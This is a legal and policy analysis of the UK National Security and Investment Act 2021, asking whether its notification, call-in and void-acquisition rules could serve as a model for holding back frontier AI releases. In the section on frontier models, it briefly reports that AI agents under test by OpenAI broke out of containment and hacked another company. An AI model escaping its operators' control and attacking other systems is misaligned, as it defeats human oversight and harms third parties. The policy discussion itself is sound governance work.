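# The UK's National Security and Investment Act as a precedent for holding back AI model releases

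## What the Act does and what a hold on an AI release would be

The UK Parliament's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021) lets ministers examine company takeovers and asset transfers for national security risks, then impose conditions on them, block them or unwind them. It became law on 29 April 2021 and took effect on 4 January 2022. Its long title limits it to risks "arising from the acquisition of control over certain types of entities and assets", so the trigger for a review is always someone gaining control of an entity or asset. Artificial intelligence is among the sensitive sectors in which a buyer may need approval before completing a purchase.

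The Act lets the UK government make a private company wait, on security grounds, before it does something that may be hard to undo. It does not cover the public release of a new AI model, but it is relevant to AI policy because UK AI policy has no equivalent power. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the Act for model releases, so whether its design would carry over has to be inferred from the Act, its record in use and the separate debate about AI.

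### Where the Act came from

Before 2022, a minister worried about a takeover on security grounds had to use the Enterprise Act 2002, which is mainly a competition statute. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021), the minister could normally intervene only in a merger between enterprises, and only if the target had a UK turnover above £70 million or the merger created or enlarged a 25 per cent share of supply of some good or service. The minister served a notice, and the Competition and Markets Authority, the competition regulator, investigated and reported. The minister could then accept undertakings from the parties or order a second, deeper investigation. An interim order could stop the parties from prejudicing the inquiry. But the companies had no general duty to ask first, and the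 merger under review might already have gone through.

Thresholds of that size make more sense for competition policy than for security, since a firm with few customers can own technology that a hostile state wants. The government first amended the old law, lowering the turnover threshold to £1 million in June 2018 for firms in military and dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses), computer processing units and quantum technology. In July 2020 it extended the lower threshold to artificial intelligence, cryptographic authentication and advanced materials, so AI was already a sensitive sector in UK merger law before the new Act existed.

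The government pursued the longer reform at the same time, publishing a consultation paper in October 2017 and detailed proposals in July 2018. The proposals were directed at hostile actors who use ownership of businesses and assets, or influence over them, to harm the country. They did not include mandatory notification, which the government added only in 2020, after the consultation, for some transactions in specified sectors. Under that system, the buyer must have clearance before the deal takes place, which is the feature that matters most for a comparison with AI releases.

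The Act replaced the security part of the Enterprise Act regime and left the other parts, such as competition and media plurality, in place. A minister in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, now makes the decisions, with advice from the department's Investment Security Unit, which runs the Act. The Act gives the power to "the Secretary of State", and a 2023 order allows more than one minister to exercise it.

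### What it means to suspend a deal

Suppose a chip company agrees to buy 60 per cent of the shares in a British firm that develops AI. The two sides may negotiate and sign a contract, but they must not complete the deal by transferring the shares until the minister approves it. Lawyers call this suspensive effect. If the buyer completes without approval, the acquisition is void. Even if the buyer has paid and is already giving orders to the staff, it does not legally own the shares unless the minister later validates the deal.

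This happens without a court having to intervene. It also gives people other than the buyer a reason to insist on waiting, since a bank is unlikely to lend against shares its customer does not own. Buyers in most of the economy have no such duty to wait, though the minister can still call in a deal for examination.

Like the Act's waiting period, a hold on an AI release would be a legally binding delay while an authority decides whether the release may go ahead. The Act's sanction would be harder to copy. Ownership of shares is a legal status, so the law can withhold it by declaring that it never passed. Declaring a model's release void would not bring back the copies already released, so a hold would presumably have to be enforced through penalties or some control over the model itself.

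### Frontier models, weights and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so it can lose that status within a year. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer. A company can offer the model as an online service, paid or free, while keeping the weights on computers it runs or rents. It can then restrict the service or switch it off. Or the company can publish the weights, in which case anyone can download, copy and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, notes that Chinese developers increasingly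 produce such "open-weight" models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. The committee also heard, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, that developers cannot reliably recall some models once people have copied and distributed them widely.

Switching off a service is not a fully dependable way to withdraw an AI model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report, covers what the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic told the same committee in October 2026. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could halt the deployment or training of a model it controlled, or decide not to release it. Anthropic's representative promised to withdraw a model if a British agency produced convincing evidence of danger. Both added that other firms may run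 a model on their own infrastructure, where its developer does not have full control. Switching off a service also does not undo what users have already done with it.

A hold on model weights has to come before they are published, because an authority can achieve very little afterwards. If the model is offered as a service, an authority that acts late can still cut off further use.

A hold on release would also miss the training, testing and internal use that happen before outsiders get access, and things go wrong at that stage too. In *Cyber security*, a column for the broadcaster LBC, Miller recalls how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 broke out and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A release hold would not have applied to that test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats weak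 controls on training, internal deployment and containment as a gap separate from the lack of a power to stop deployment.

### The UK position in December 2026

No UK authority can currently delay the release of a frontier model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also say that it relies on companies' goodwill, has no legal power to make them share models, and has had its access threatened. In October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI had "once again" obtained major US models before their release, which may mean that its access had been interrupted.

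Two parliamentary committees examined the arrangement in the autumn and found the same gap. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September, states that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of systems that pose unacceptable risks. UK law applies mainly once a system is deployed, which puts the responsibility on users rather than designers. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that under voluntary cooperation, AISI may not get to see a new model before release and a developer may not disclose an incident. It also found that nothing guarantees a company will act on AISI's conclusions if the two disagree about a model's safety, which is the situation a release hold would be for.

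Ministers have mostly relied on requests to developers. In August, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he would look at regulation to force testing before deployment if it came to seem the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, he told developers that they should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the accompanying measures contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

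A week later the government went somewhat further. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the cyber defences of essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the aim as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Commentators disagree about how much the clause would allow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece by Smith (2026), reads the clause as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller reads it as a power to gather information after an incident in which somebody lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. He adds that when an MP asked the minister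 for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's reading is closer to the government's stated aim. Neither writer describes a power to hold back a release, and the bill was not yet law at the start of December.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took questions from the Liaison Committee of senior MPs. According to the official account, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency in 2027. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government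 has no timetable for an AI bill. Meanwhile, AISI's funding has grown, most recently by £120 million according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

A British power to hold releases would have limited reach. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes, and they are outside UK jurisdiction. A UK authority might keep such a firm's service from British customers, but it could hardly stop the firm from launching elsewhere, and weights published abroad would reach Britain anyway. A hold would also disadvantage British users by adding to the delays they already face. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that even without such a power, 7 per cent of model releases reached the UK later than the US or not at all, against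 11 per cent for the EU.

### Whether the design would carry over

A national security test may not fit the risks of an AI model. The Act's test concerns danger that comes with a change of control, because the same algorithm may be harmless with one owner and a threat with another. A frontier model can be dangerous whoever owns it, because of what its users do with it or because it escapes its operator's control. Some of these dangers are clearly matters of national security. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned with privacy, the treatment of minorities and people's ability to challenge decisions that AI has shaped. A security test would probably not cover most of those harms. This is a more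 serious defect if a hold is meant to screen models for harm in general than if it is meant to stop a few catastrophic releases.

Under the Act, a minister makes the decisions, with advice from officials. For AI, much of the government's technical knowledge is in AISI, which is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risks society should accept, but it also wants a separate regulator to have the power to delay a deployment, as the Society for Computers & Law reports. These positions are compatible if ministers set the limit on risk and someone else applies it to each model. The Act instead has the minister both publish a statement of how he or she expects to use the power to call deals in and decide the individual cases.

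The evidence on both points is uneven. The text of the Act shows what a minister's powers cover and when a deal has to wait, but not how ministers behave. The official statistics show how many deals were held and for how long. They are the nearest available guide to the burden on developers, although a takeover and a model launch run to different timetables. Ministers' orders, and the court judgments on them, are better evidence of what ministers have been willing to stop and how closely judges examine their reasons. The closest case in subject matter is the US government's 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by Anthropic, but it is a single case from another legal system. The British committee reports and draft laws address most directly which test to apply and who should decide, but their proposals are untried.

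## The statute: how a deal is notified, held and decided

When a deal is in one of the sensitive sectors, the buyer notifies the government and waits. The minister then has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment, which ends in clearance or an order. The legal test gets stricter along the way, from a suspicion that a deal may be risky to a finding that it probably is.

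### What counts as gaining control

Section 8 of the Act sets out four ways of gaining control of an entity, usually a company. First, a buyer gains control when its shareholding rises above 25 per cent, rises above 50 per cent, or reaches 75 per cent. Second, the same thresholds apply to its share of the voting rights. Third, a buyer gains control if it acquires enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs, whatever percentage that takes. Fourth, it gains control if it acquires an interest or right that lets it materially influence the company's policy.

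The percentages follow company law. Shareholders need more than half of the votes to pass an ordinary resolution. They need 75 per cent to pass a special resolution, for example to change the company's constitution, so anyone with more than 25 per cent can block one. This is why a holding of exactly 75 per cent counts as a new level of control and a holding of exactly 25 per cent does not.

The government's guidance for buyers, *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, gives the example of an investor that owns 20 per cent of a company and buys another 10 per cent. This takes it past 25 per cent, which is a trigger event. Buying a further 10 per cent brings it to 40 per cent, which usually is not a trigger event. Another 15 per cent takes it to 55 per cent, and the Act applies again. Material influence is less clear-cut. In another example, an investor with only 20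 per cent may have it because it is the largest shareholder and its expertise makes the others likely to follow its lead.

Buyers cannot avoid the thresholds by buying through other companies or by splitting a stake among allies. Suppose company A buys 51 per cent of company B, which owns 51 per cent of company C, which owns 26 per cent of company D. A then gains control of D under the Act without buying any of its shares directly. For split stakes, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy gives the example of three investors with 20 per cent each who coordinate their votes. When the last one buys in, the Act treats each as having acquired 60 per cent.

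Section 6 requires a buyer to notify the government if it gains control through shares, voting rights or the power to pass or block resolutions, and if the company carries on listed activities in the UK. Those activities fall in 17 sectors, including artificial intelligence. Ministers can change the rules by regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. A buyer that gains only material influence does not have to notify the government, and at present a buyer of assets such as software does not have to either. The minister can still call in both kinds of deal.

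Even a transfer between two companies in the same group can require notification. In 2026, a law firm's note, Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*, reported that the government had confirmed exemptions for genuine reorganisations of this kind and for some insolvency appointments. Ministers had not yet laid the regulations to create them before Parliament, so the duty to notify still applied.

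The duty to notify, and the severe consequences of ignoring it, therefore depend mostly on facts that a buyer can check. Where control is a matter of judgement, the minister has to start the process. A hold on AI releases would need a similar division, but it would be harder to draw. A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model, but whether the model is dangerous is, like material influence, a matter of judgement.

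### Notice and the 30-day review

Section 14 requires whoever would gain control to give notice before gaining it. According to the government's guidance, they should notify once the terms are fairly stable and the parties intend in good faith to proceed. Signs of this include heads of terms (a short document listing a deal's main points), financing or discussion by the board. If the deal changes after clearance, the new version may count as a separate trigger event that the clearance does not cover. A similar problem would often arise with AI, because developers keep changing models up to and after launch. A release hold would need a rule on how much a model may change before its clearance lapses.

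The minister must accept or reject the notice "as soon as reasonably practicable". The minister may reject a notice that does not meet the requirements of the Act or the regulations on form and content, or that contains too little information to decide whether to call the deal in, and must give the buyer written reasons for a rejection. The government aims to decide within five working days, but the median for mandatory notices in 2025–26 was 11, according to National Law Review's *Fifth NSI Act Annual Report*.

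Delay at this point matters because the 30-working-day review period begins only when the minister tells the buyer that the notice has been accepted, and the Act sets no fixed limit on how long that can take. Working days exclude weekends and bank holidays in any part of the UK, so a Scottish bank holiday adds a day to the review of a purchase in London.

By the end of the 30-day review period, the minister must either call the deal in or tell the buyer that the government will take no further action. The minister can demand information during the review, but this does not extend the deadline.

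Outside the notifiable cases, section 18 allows the seller, the buyer or the company concerned to give a voluntary notice. The minister has the same 30 working days to respond. The parties may complete the deal while they wait, but the minister may later unwind it. The benefit of a voluntary notice is that clearance is final unless someone gave the government false or misleading information.

### Void acquisitions and later approval

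Under section 13, a notifiable acquisition is void if it is completed without approval or in a way that departs from a final order. It is void from the moment of completion, whether or not the parties knew the rule.

The acquisition, the step by which the buyer would have gained control, is void, but the company carries on as before. Sections 13 to 17 do not cover repayment of the price or votes the buyer has cast in the meantime, so the parties would presumably have to rely on their contract and the general law.

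Under section 1(2), the minister must disregard the fact that a purchase is void when considering whether a trigger event has taken place. Otherwise, a buyer might argue that the void purchase never gave it control, so there was no trigger event to examine.

The minister can validate a void acquisition retrospectively. Under section 15, the minister has six months after becoming aware of the acquisition to call it in or issue a validation notice. Anyone "materially affected", which could include a seller or a lender as well as the buyer, can also apply for validation under section 16. If the minister accepts the application, he or she must make the same choice within 30 working days. National Law Review counts 42 such applications in 2025–26, so some buyers do miss the duty to notify and later try to correct it.

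Under section 17, if the minister calls in the acquisition and then clears it, he or she must issue a validation notice. If the minister makes a final order instead, the Act treats the acquisition as approved only to the extent that it complies with the order, so a purchase can end up partly valid and partly void.

If the minister issues a validation notice for a deal completed without approval, the law treats the deal as having been approved when it was completed. The buyer has still committed an offence under section 32 by completing without approval.

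### Calling a deal in

The minister begins a full assessment by giving a call-in notice under section 1. He or she must reasonably suspect that a trigger event has already happened, is under way or is in contemplation, and that national security is or could be at risk as a result. The threshold is low because a reasonable suspicion of a possible risk is enough. Neither the Act nor the regulations define "national security" (Mondaq).

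A deal can be in contemplation well before completion. In an example from the government's guidance, a buyer has signed heads of terms for the whole of a UK company but is still negotiating, and the government would probably treat that deal as in contemplation. Under section 12, signing an option to buy shares later does not by itself put the purchase in contemplation. Whether it is in contemplation depends on all the circumstances, including how likely the holder is to use the option.

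Before calling in any deal, the minister must publish a statement of how the government expects to use the power. Section 4 requires consultation on a draft, and either House of Parliament can reject the statement within 40 days of its being laid. The minister must review the statement at least every five years and have regard to it before each call-in. But under section 1(8) nothing in the statement limits the power, so companies can use the statement as a guide to what the minister is likely to do, but not to rule out a call-in.

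Under section 2, the minister can call in a completed deal only within six months of becoming aware of the trigger event and within five years of the event itself. The five-year limit does not apply to a void acquisition, so a buyer that fails to notify cannot avoid a call-in by waiting five years. The six-month limit still applies.

The minister may give only one call-in notice for each trigger event, unless false or misleading information materially affected a decision. In that case, section 22 lets the minister revoke the decision and call the deal in again within six months of discovering the problem.

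This finality is reasonable for takeovers, because the minister can usually find out at the time who the buyer is and what the company does. If somebody else later takes over the buyer, that is a new trigger event. Finality would suit AI models less well, because users may find dangerous uses that no test revealed before release, even if nobody lied to the authority. A release hold modelled on the Act would need a wider power to reopen a clearance.

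### The assessment and its clock

Once the minister has called a deal in, section 23 allows an initial period of 30 working days, starting on the day the buyer receives the notice. The minister can add 45 more if he or she reasonably considers that the assessment needs the extra time and reasonably believes that a risk to national security has arisen from the trigger event or would arise if it went ahead. This is a stricter test than the one for calling a deal in, for which suspicion is enough.

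After those 75 working days, the minister can extend the assessment only if the buyer agrees in writing. The minister must also be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the risk exists or would exist, and must need the time to decide whether to make a final order or what to put in it. The minister and the buyer can agree to more than one extension. The buyer may have good reason to agree, because the alternative may be a prohibition.

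An assessment can last longer than the set number of working days, because the clock stops when the minister demands information or requires a witness to attend. Under section 24, days do not count from when the minister tells the parties about the demand until the minister confirms that the recipient has complied or that the time for complying has run out. According to the government's guidance, the pause lasts until the government is satisfied with the answers. The Act is slightly more favourable to the parties, because the pause ends even if the recipient never answers. However, the minister can issue several demands, each of which must be proportionate to its purpose.

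An authority assessing an AI model would want a similar rule, because otherwise a developer could use up the review period by answering slowly. But the rule would also give the authority control over much of the timetable, since each new request for test results or access would lengthen the hold. A fixed limit on the total delay would give developers more certainty than the Act gives buyers.

The minister must make a final order or clear the deal before the assessment period ends. The Act does not say outright what happens if the minister does neither, but the answer seems to depend on whether the acquisition was notifiable. A deal that never needed approval could go ahead, because the minister can make a final order only during the assessment period and could not call the deal in a second time. A notifiable acquisition would still lack approval, because the only forms of approval section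 13 recognises are clearance after the initial review, clearance after an assessment, and a final order that allows the deal.

A notifiable deal would be in the same position if the minister missed the deadline for the initial review or the six-month deadline for dealing with a void acquisition. The buyer's remedy would be to ask a court to review the minister's failure to act, which section 49 covers. The minister may also be able to clear the deal late, because section 26 expressly requires only final orders to be made within the assessment period.

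Anyone drafting a release hold would have to choose whether it lapses or continues when the authority misses its deadline. An understaffed authority might let a dangerous model through if the hold lapses, or could keep a harmless one off the market without ever giving a reason if it continues. For notifiable acquisitions, which are in sectors the government has already identified as sensitive, the Act takes the more cautious course and continues the hold.

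### Interim and final orders

An interim order prevents changes during the assessment that would limit what the minister can later decide. It might stop the buyer from merging the two businesses or moving assets out of the company. A final order settles the case. The National Security and Investment Act's tests for the two orders differ mainly in what the minister has to conclude about the risk.

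| | Interim order (section 25) | Final order (section 26) |
|---|---|---|
| When the minister can make it | During the assessment period | During the assessment period |
| Finding about the risk | None beyond the suspicion needed for the call-in | On the balance of probabilities, the trigger event has caused a risk to national security or would cause one |
| Permitted purpose | To prevent, reverse or mitigate action that might prejudice the minister's functions in the case | To prevent, remedy or mitigate the risk |
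| Limit on the terms | The minister reasonably considers them necessary and proportionate | The minister reasonably considers them necessary and proportionate |
| Representations from the parties | No express duty to consider them beforehand | The minister must consider any he or she receives |
| Publication | No duty to publish | The minister must publish a notice, but may leave out sensitive material |
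| When it ends | On clearance, when a final order takes effect, on revocation or at a time fixed by or under the order | On revocation or at a time fixed by or under the order |

Either order can require or forbid particular actions and can appoint someone to supervise. It can cover a person's conduct abroad only if that person is a UK national, lives in the UK, is a body formed under UK law or carries on business in the UK. The minister must keep every order under review and may vary or revoke it. The order or accompanying material must give reasons, but the minister can withhold details that would harm national security or someone's commercial interests.

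The minister can make an interim order only after calling the deal in. This matters little for notifiable acquisitions, because the parties already have to wait. In other cases the parties can complete the deal during the initial review. If completion would cause damage that could not be undone later, the minister has to call the deal in early to stop it.

The interim order is probably the closest thing in the Act to a hold on an AI release. It lets the minister stop someone from acting before anyone has established that the action is dangerous, and it does not depend on declaring anything void. It could not simply replace the automatic duty to wait, because the minister has to know about the plan in time to intervene. A hold on AI releases would therefore still need some duty to notify.

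A hold also costs money, and the Act provides little financial help. Under section 30, the minister can, with the Treasury's consent, give loans, guarantees or other financial assistance as a consequence of a final order, but not of an interim order. The government says in its guidance that this is not a general compensation scheme and that it expects to use it very rarely. Under a similar rule, a developer whose model was eventually cleared would get nothing for the delay.

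### Offences and civil penalties

Section 32 makes it a crime to complete a notifiable acquisition without approval, and section 33 makes it a crime to disobey an interim or final order, in both cases unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence for either is five years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term is two years for withholding or destroying information that the minister has demanded, knowingly supplying false information, or using or disclosing certain information gathered under the Act without authorisation.

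These offences apply anywhere in the world and to offenders of any nationality. Directors and other senior officers are also guilty of an offence their company commits if they consented to it or connived at it, or if it was due to their neglect. In England and Wales, only the Director of Public Prosecutions can bring a case.

The minister can impose a civil penalty without a prosecution, but must first be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, that the person committed the offence. Nobody can receive both a civil penalty and a conviction for the same offence. The person can appeal to the High Court (the Court of Session in Scotland) within 28 days and need not pay until the court has decided the appeal, unless it orders otherwise.

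A business that completes a deal without approval or breaches an order can face a fixed penalty of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore £50 million for a firm with a turnover of £1 billion, and £10 million for any firm with a turnover below £200 million. A business that breaches an order can also face a daily penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher.

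The penalties over information are much smaller, at most £30,000 plus up to £15,000 a day for failing to comply with a demand. Fines of that size would have little effect on a large AI company, and an authority would depend on the company for much of what it knew about a new model. The threat of prison for individuals might matter more. The minister can also ask a court for an injunction to enforce a demand for information or an order, even against someone outside the UK.

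The Act does not provide for an injunction to enforce the duty to notify. A hold on AI releases would probably need one, because it could not rely on making a release legally void.

### A 30 per cent purchase without notice

Suppose an investment firm with no existing stake buys 30 per cent of a UK company whose AI work is on the statutory list, and overlooks the duty to notify. Six months later, a bank's lawyers spot the mistake while checking the shares as security for a loan, and the firm applies for retrospective validation. The case might then run as follows.

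| Date | Event | Effect under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | The firm completes the purchase | The acquisition is void, and the firm has committed an offence unless it has a reasonable excuse |
| 1 September 2025 | The minister learns of the purchase from the application | The minister has until 28 February 2026 to call it in or validate it |
| 8 September 2025 | The minister accepts the application | A review of 30 working days begins, ending on 17 October |
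| 13 October 2025 | The minister calls the acquisition in and makes an interim order | The initial assessment period begins and would end on 21 November |
| 3 November 2025 | The minister demands information and tells the parties | The clock stops |
| 14 November 2025 | The minister confirms that the firm has complied | The clock restarts on 17 November, and the initial period now ends on 8 December |
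| 8 December 2025 | The minister extends the assessment | A further 45 working days begin on 9 December |
| 13 February 2026 | The additional period ends | The minister must have decided, unless the firm has agreed to a further extension |

The ten working days not counted because of the information request move the final deadline from 30 January to 13 February. The count also leaves out 1 December, which was a bank holiday only in Scotland. The assessment takes four months from call-in to deadline.

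If the minister clears the purchase, he or she must validate it, and the firm then counts as having owned the shares since March 2025. If the minister instead orders the firm to hold no more than 20 per cent, the part of the purchase that complies becomes valid and the rest stays void. If the minister prohibits the purchase, all of it stays void. It also all stays void if the minister has done nothing by 13 February and the firm has not agreed to an extension, even though the minister can no longer make a final order.

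The firm could face a penalty in any of these cases. With a worldwide turnover of £100 million, it could have to pay at most £10 million for completing the purchase without approval. When setting the amount, the minister would have to consider the seriousness of the offence, the need to deter others, the firm's ability to pay and any steps it had taken to put things right, which would presumably include its application. If nobody had noticed the mistake, the minister could still have called the purchase in after March 2030, even though the five-year limit would have protected an ordinary deal by then.

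### What the text leaves to ministers

The Act's wording would allow a minister to call in a great many deals or very few. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that the government cleared 95.6 per cent of the notifications it reviewed in 2025–26 without further action, though the Act did not require it to clear so many.

The Act also does not determine how ministers weigh security against the wish for foreign investment. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Dan Spacie argues that Labour governments have felt both pressures since 2024. He thinks it remains uncertain which capabilities the present government will decide Britain must control. An AI developer facing a hold with equally broad terms would find the decision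 just as hard to predict, at least until the authority had built up a record of cases.

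## The statute applied to AI: companies, model weights and model access

Under the Act, a minister can examine the purchase of a company that works on AI, or a deal in which someone gains control of an asset such as software. The power over companies relies on a detailed definition of AI but has little to do with releases. The power over assets is more relevant, because a release lets other people use a model. No court appears to have decided whether that is enough for the Act to apply, so applying it to a release means reasoning from its wording.

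### The AI sector and its planned narrowing

The 2021 regulations that list the sensitive sectors define artificial intelligence as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. A company belongs to the sector if it researches AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use it, for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

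A general-purpose developer may not build its models for any one use, so the list of purposes leaves it slightly uncertain whether such a developer is in the sector. A developer whose models find weaknesses in software would probably be in the sector because of its cyber security work, while a company whose AI only recommends films would probably be outside it.

In July 2025 the UK Government proposed changes to this definition in a consultation paper, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025). Companies that use "off the shelf" AI in their internal processes would leave the sector. Companies that develop AI systems would enter it if their work created or improved AI capabilities, increased the speed of computation or led to technology unavailable to consumers. Creating or improving AI capabilities describes a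 frontier developer's work more directly than the 2021 purposes do. The government expected the changes to remove between 1 and 50 businesses from the sector and reduce notifications by between 1 and 10 a year.

Of the 25 respondents who commented on AI, some thought the draft would still make buyers notify routine, low-risk deals. Their suggestions included a threshold based on computing power, an exemption for companies that only license another firm's AI, and a rule that minor technical changes do not count as modifying a system.

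The government announced its decisions on 12 March 2026 in its response of the same title (UK Government, 2026). It will exclude from the AI sector routine business use of AI systems, use of AI licensed from a third party, and some of the modification and testing that companies do when they deploy a system. The sector will then consist mainly of companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. The government was still considering which kinds of testing should count, and its list of changes did not include a threshold for computing power.

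None of this had become law by the autumn. The UK Government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, the press release that accompanied the decisions, promised regulations later in 2026 and confirmed that the old rules would apply until then. Ministers had not laid the regulations before Parliament when Mondaq published its note, and on 28 September Dan Spacie wrote for RUSI that the sector changes were subject to secondary legislation. No announcement of the regulations appears to have followed, so the 2021 definition probably still applies in December.

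Both versions of the definition apply only when someone buys into a company. A London developer could train a dangerous model and publish its weights without notifying anyone, because nobody would have acquired shares. An investor buying 30 per cent of that developer would need approval even if the developer had no plans to release a model.

The purchase of a large stake in a developer could still let the minister block a release indirectly. Suppose the investor wanted the developer to publish weights it had kept secret. If the minister found that this influence would endanger national security, a final order might allow the purchase on condition that the weights stay private. But a developer that never sells a large stake would not face such a condition.

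### Model weights as an asset

Under section 7, a qualifying asset can be land, movable property, or ideas, information or techniques with "industrial, commercial or other economic value". The section's examples include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights are not listed, but the list is not exhaustive. Weights are information, and developers charge for their use, so they almost certainly qualify. They may also count as software or as a trade secret.

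According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The UK National Security and Investment Bill*, a law firm's commentary written before the Act passed, including intangible assets of this kind significantly expanded the range of transactions open to national security review. The Act expands that range further by setting a low threshold for gaining control of an asset. Under section 9, a person gains control by acquiring "a right or interest in, or in relation to, the asset" that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. Use includes altering, exploiting or destroying the asset.

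Assets have no equivalent of the 25 per cent threshold for shares, and a right over an asset need not be exclusive. *Part 1* of the official explanatory notes confirms that any right or interest is enough if it lets the holder use the asset or direct its use.

A licence can therefore be a trigger event. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives two examples from academic research: a collaboration gives one institution the right to use another's existing intellectual property, or a company exercises an option to take a licence. The minister could call in either. In 2022, for example, ministers used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

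Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026) describes a more recent licence to a company from a friendly country. The Norwegian firm Lace Lithography sought to license patent applications and know-how for making advanced chips from the University of Birmingham. The government approved the licence but attached notification requirements to the exercise of rights under it.

After becoming Prime Minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham transferred the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Jonathan Reynolds, the department's Secretary of State, now decides cases under the Act.

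Section 11 exempts assets that an individual acquires for purposes wholly or mainly outside their trade, business or craft, except land and items on certain export-control lists. Ministers can remove further kinds of asset from the exemption by regulations, so they could in principle bring a private person's download of model weights within the Act.

### Four ways of using or sharing a model

The asset rules fit some ways of sharing a model much better than others. The answers in the table are inferences from the wording of the Act, and a court might disagree with them.

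| Situation | Does anyone gain control of an asset? | Could a call-in hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer transfers its weights to one firm for that firm's exclusive use | Yes, the firm that receives them | Yes, if the minister suspects a risk and acts in time |
| Businesses pay for access to a model on the developer's computers | Arguably, each business | Perhaps for a named customer, but hardly for a whole launch |
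| A developer publishes its weights for anyone to download | Probably each business that downloads them under a licence, but usually not private individuals | Hardly, because the minister cannot name the recipients beforehand |
| A developer uses its own model internally | Probably nobody | No, unless another company also gains a right to use the model |

An exclusive transfer resembles the licences that ministers have already examined, with an agreement, a named recipient and usually some time between signing and delivery. The recipient has no duty to notify, so the minister must learn of the deal some other way, but can then call it in and make an interim order to prevent delivery. The minister can do this even if the developer keeps a copy of the weights, because the recipient still gains the use of the model. The same reasoning would apply to a cloud company that obtains the weights to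 offer the model from its own data centres.

Paid access is harder to classify, because the customer uses the model without holding the weights. On a literal reading, the contract gives the customer a right "in relation to" the model that enables them to use it. Every business subscription would then be a trigger event. So would every upgrade to a larger allowance, because the customer could use the model to a greater extent than before.

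The alternative reading is that the customer buys a service and only the developer uses the asset. Section 7 gives this reading some support because it refers to using an asset in connection with the supply of services, which is normally what the supplier does. A court might also hesitate to describe an ordinary software subscription as gaining control of an asset. But the literal reading would be less disruptive than it might seem, because customers have no duty to notify and a minister who saw no risk would not intervene.

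Browne Jacobson's examples concern rights to use the intellectual property itself, so they do not settle the question. The argument for control is stronger if the customer can train a customised version of the model, because under section 9, altering an asset counts as using it.

Even on the literal reading, the minister could not easily stop a launch. A call-in notice must describe a particular trigger event, and under section 1 the minister must give the notice to the acquirer. The minister could name a bank that had signed up for early access and hold back its access. But an interim order can only prevent action that might prejudice the minister's review, and selling the service to other customers probably would not prejudice it.

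A trigger event requires someone to gain control, and a developer that publishes weights gives it up, so publication cannot itself be the trigger event. Each business that downloads the files under a licence probably gains control of an asset, but section 11 exempts a student who downloads them as a hobby. The minister might try to call in the plan to publish, arguing that it would lead to trigger events. But there would be no acquirer to notify until the downloads began, which would be too late to prevent the release.

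Section 9 also leaves out some people who might obtain a model. A thief who copies weights from a developer's servers can use them but acquires no right to them, so the theft is probably not a trigger event. If a developer gave up all its rights in a model, people who downloaded it might not acquire a right either, because nobody could stop them from using it.

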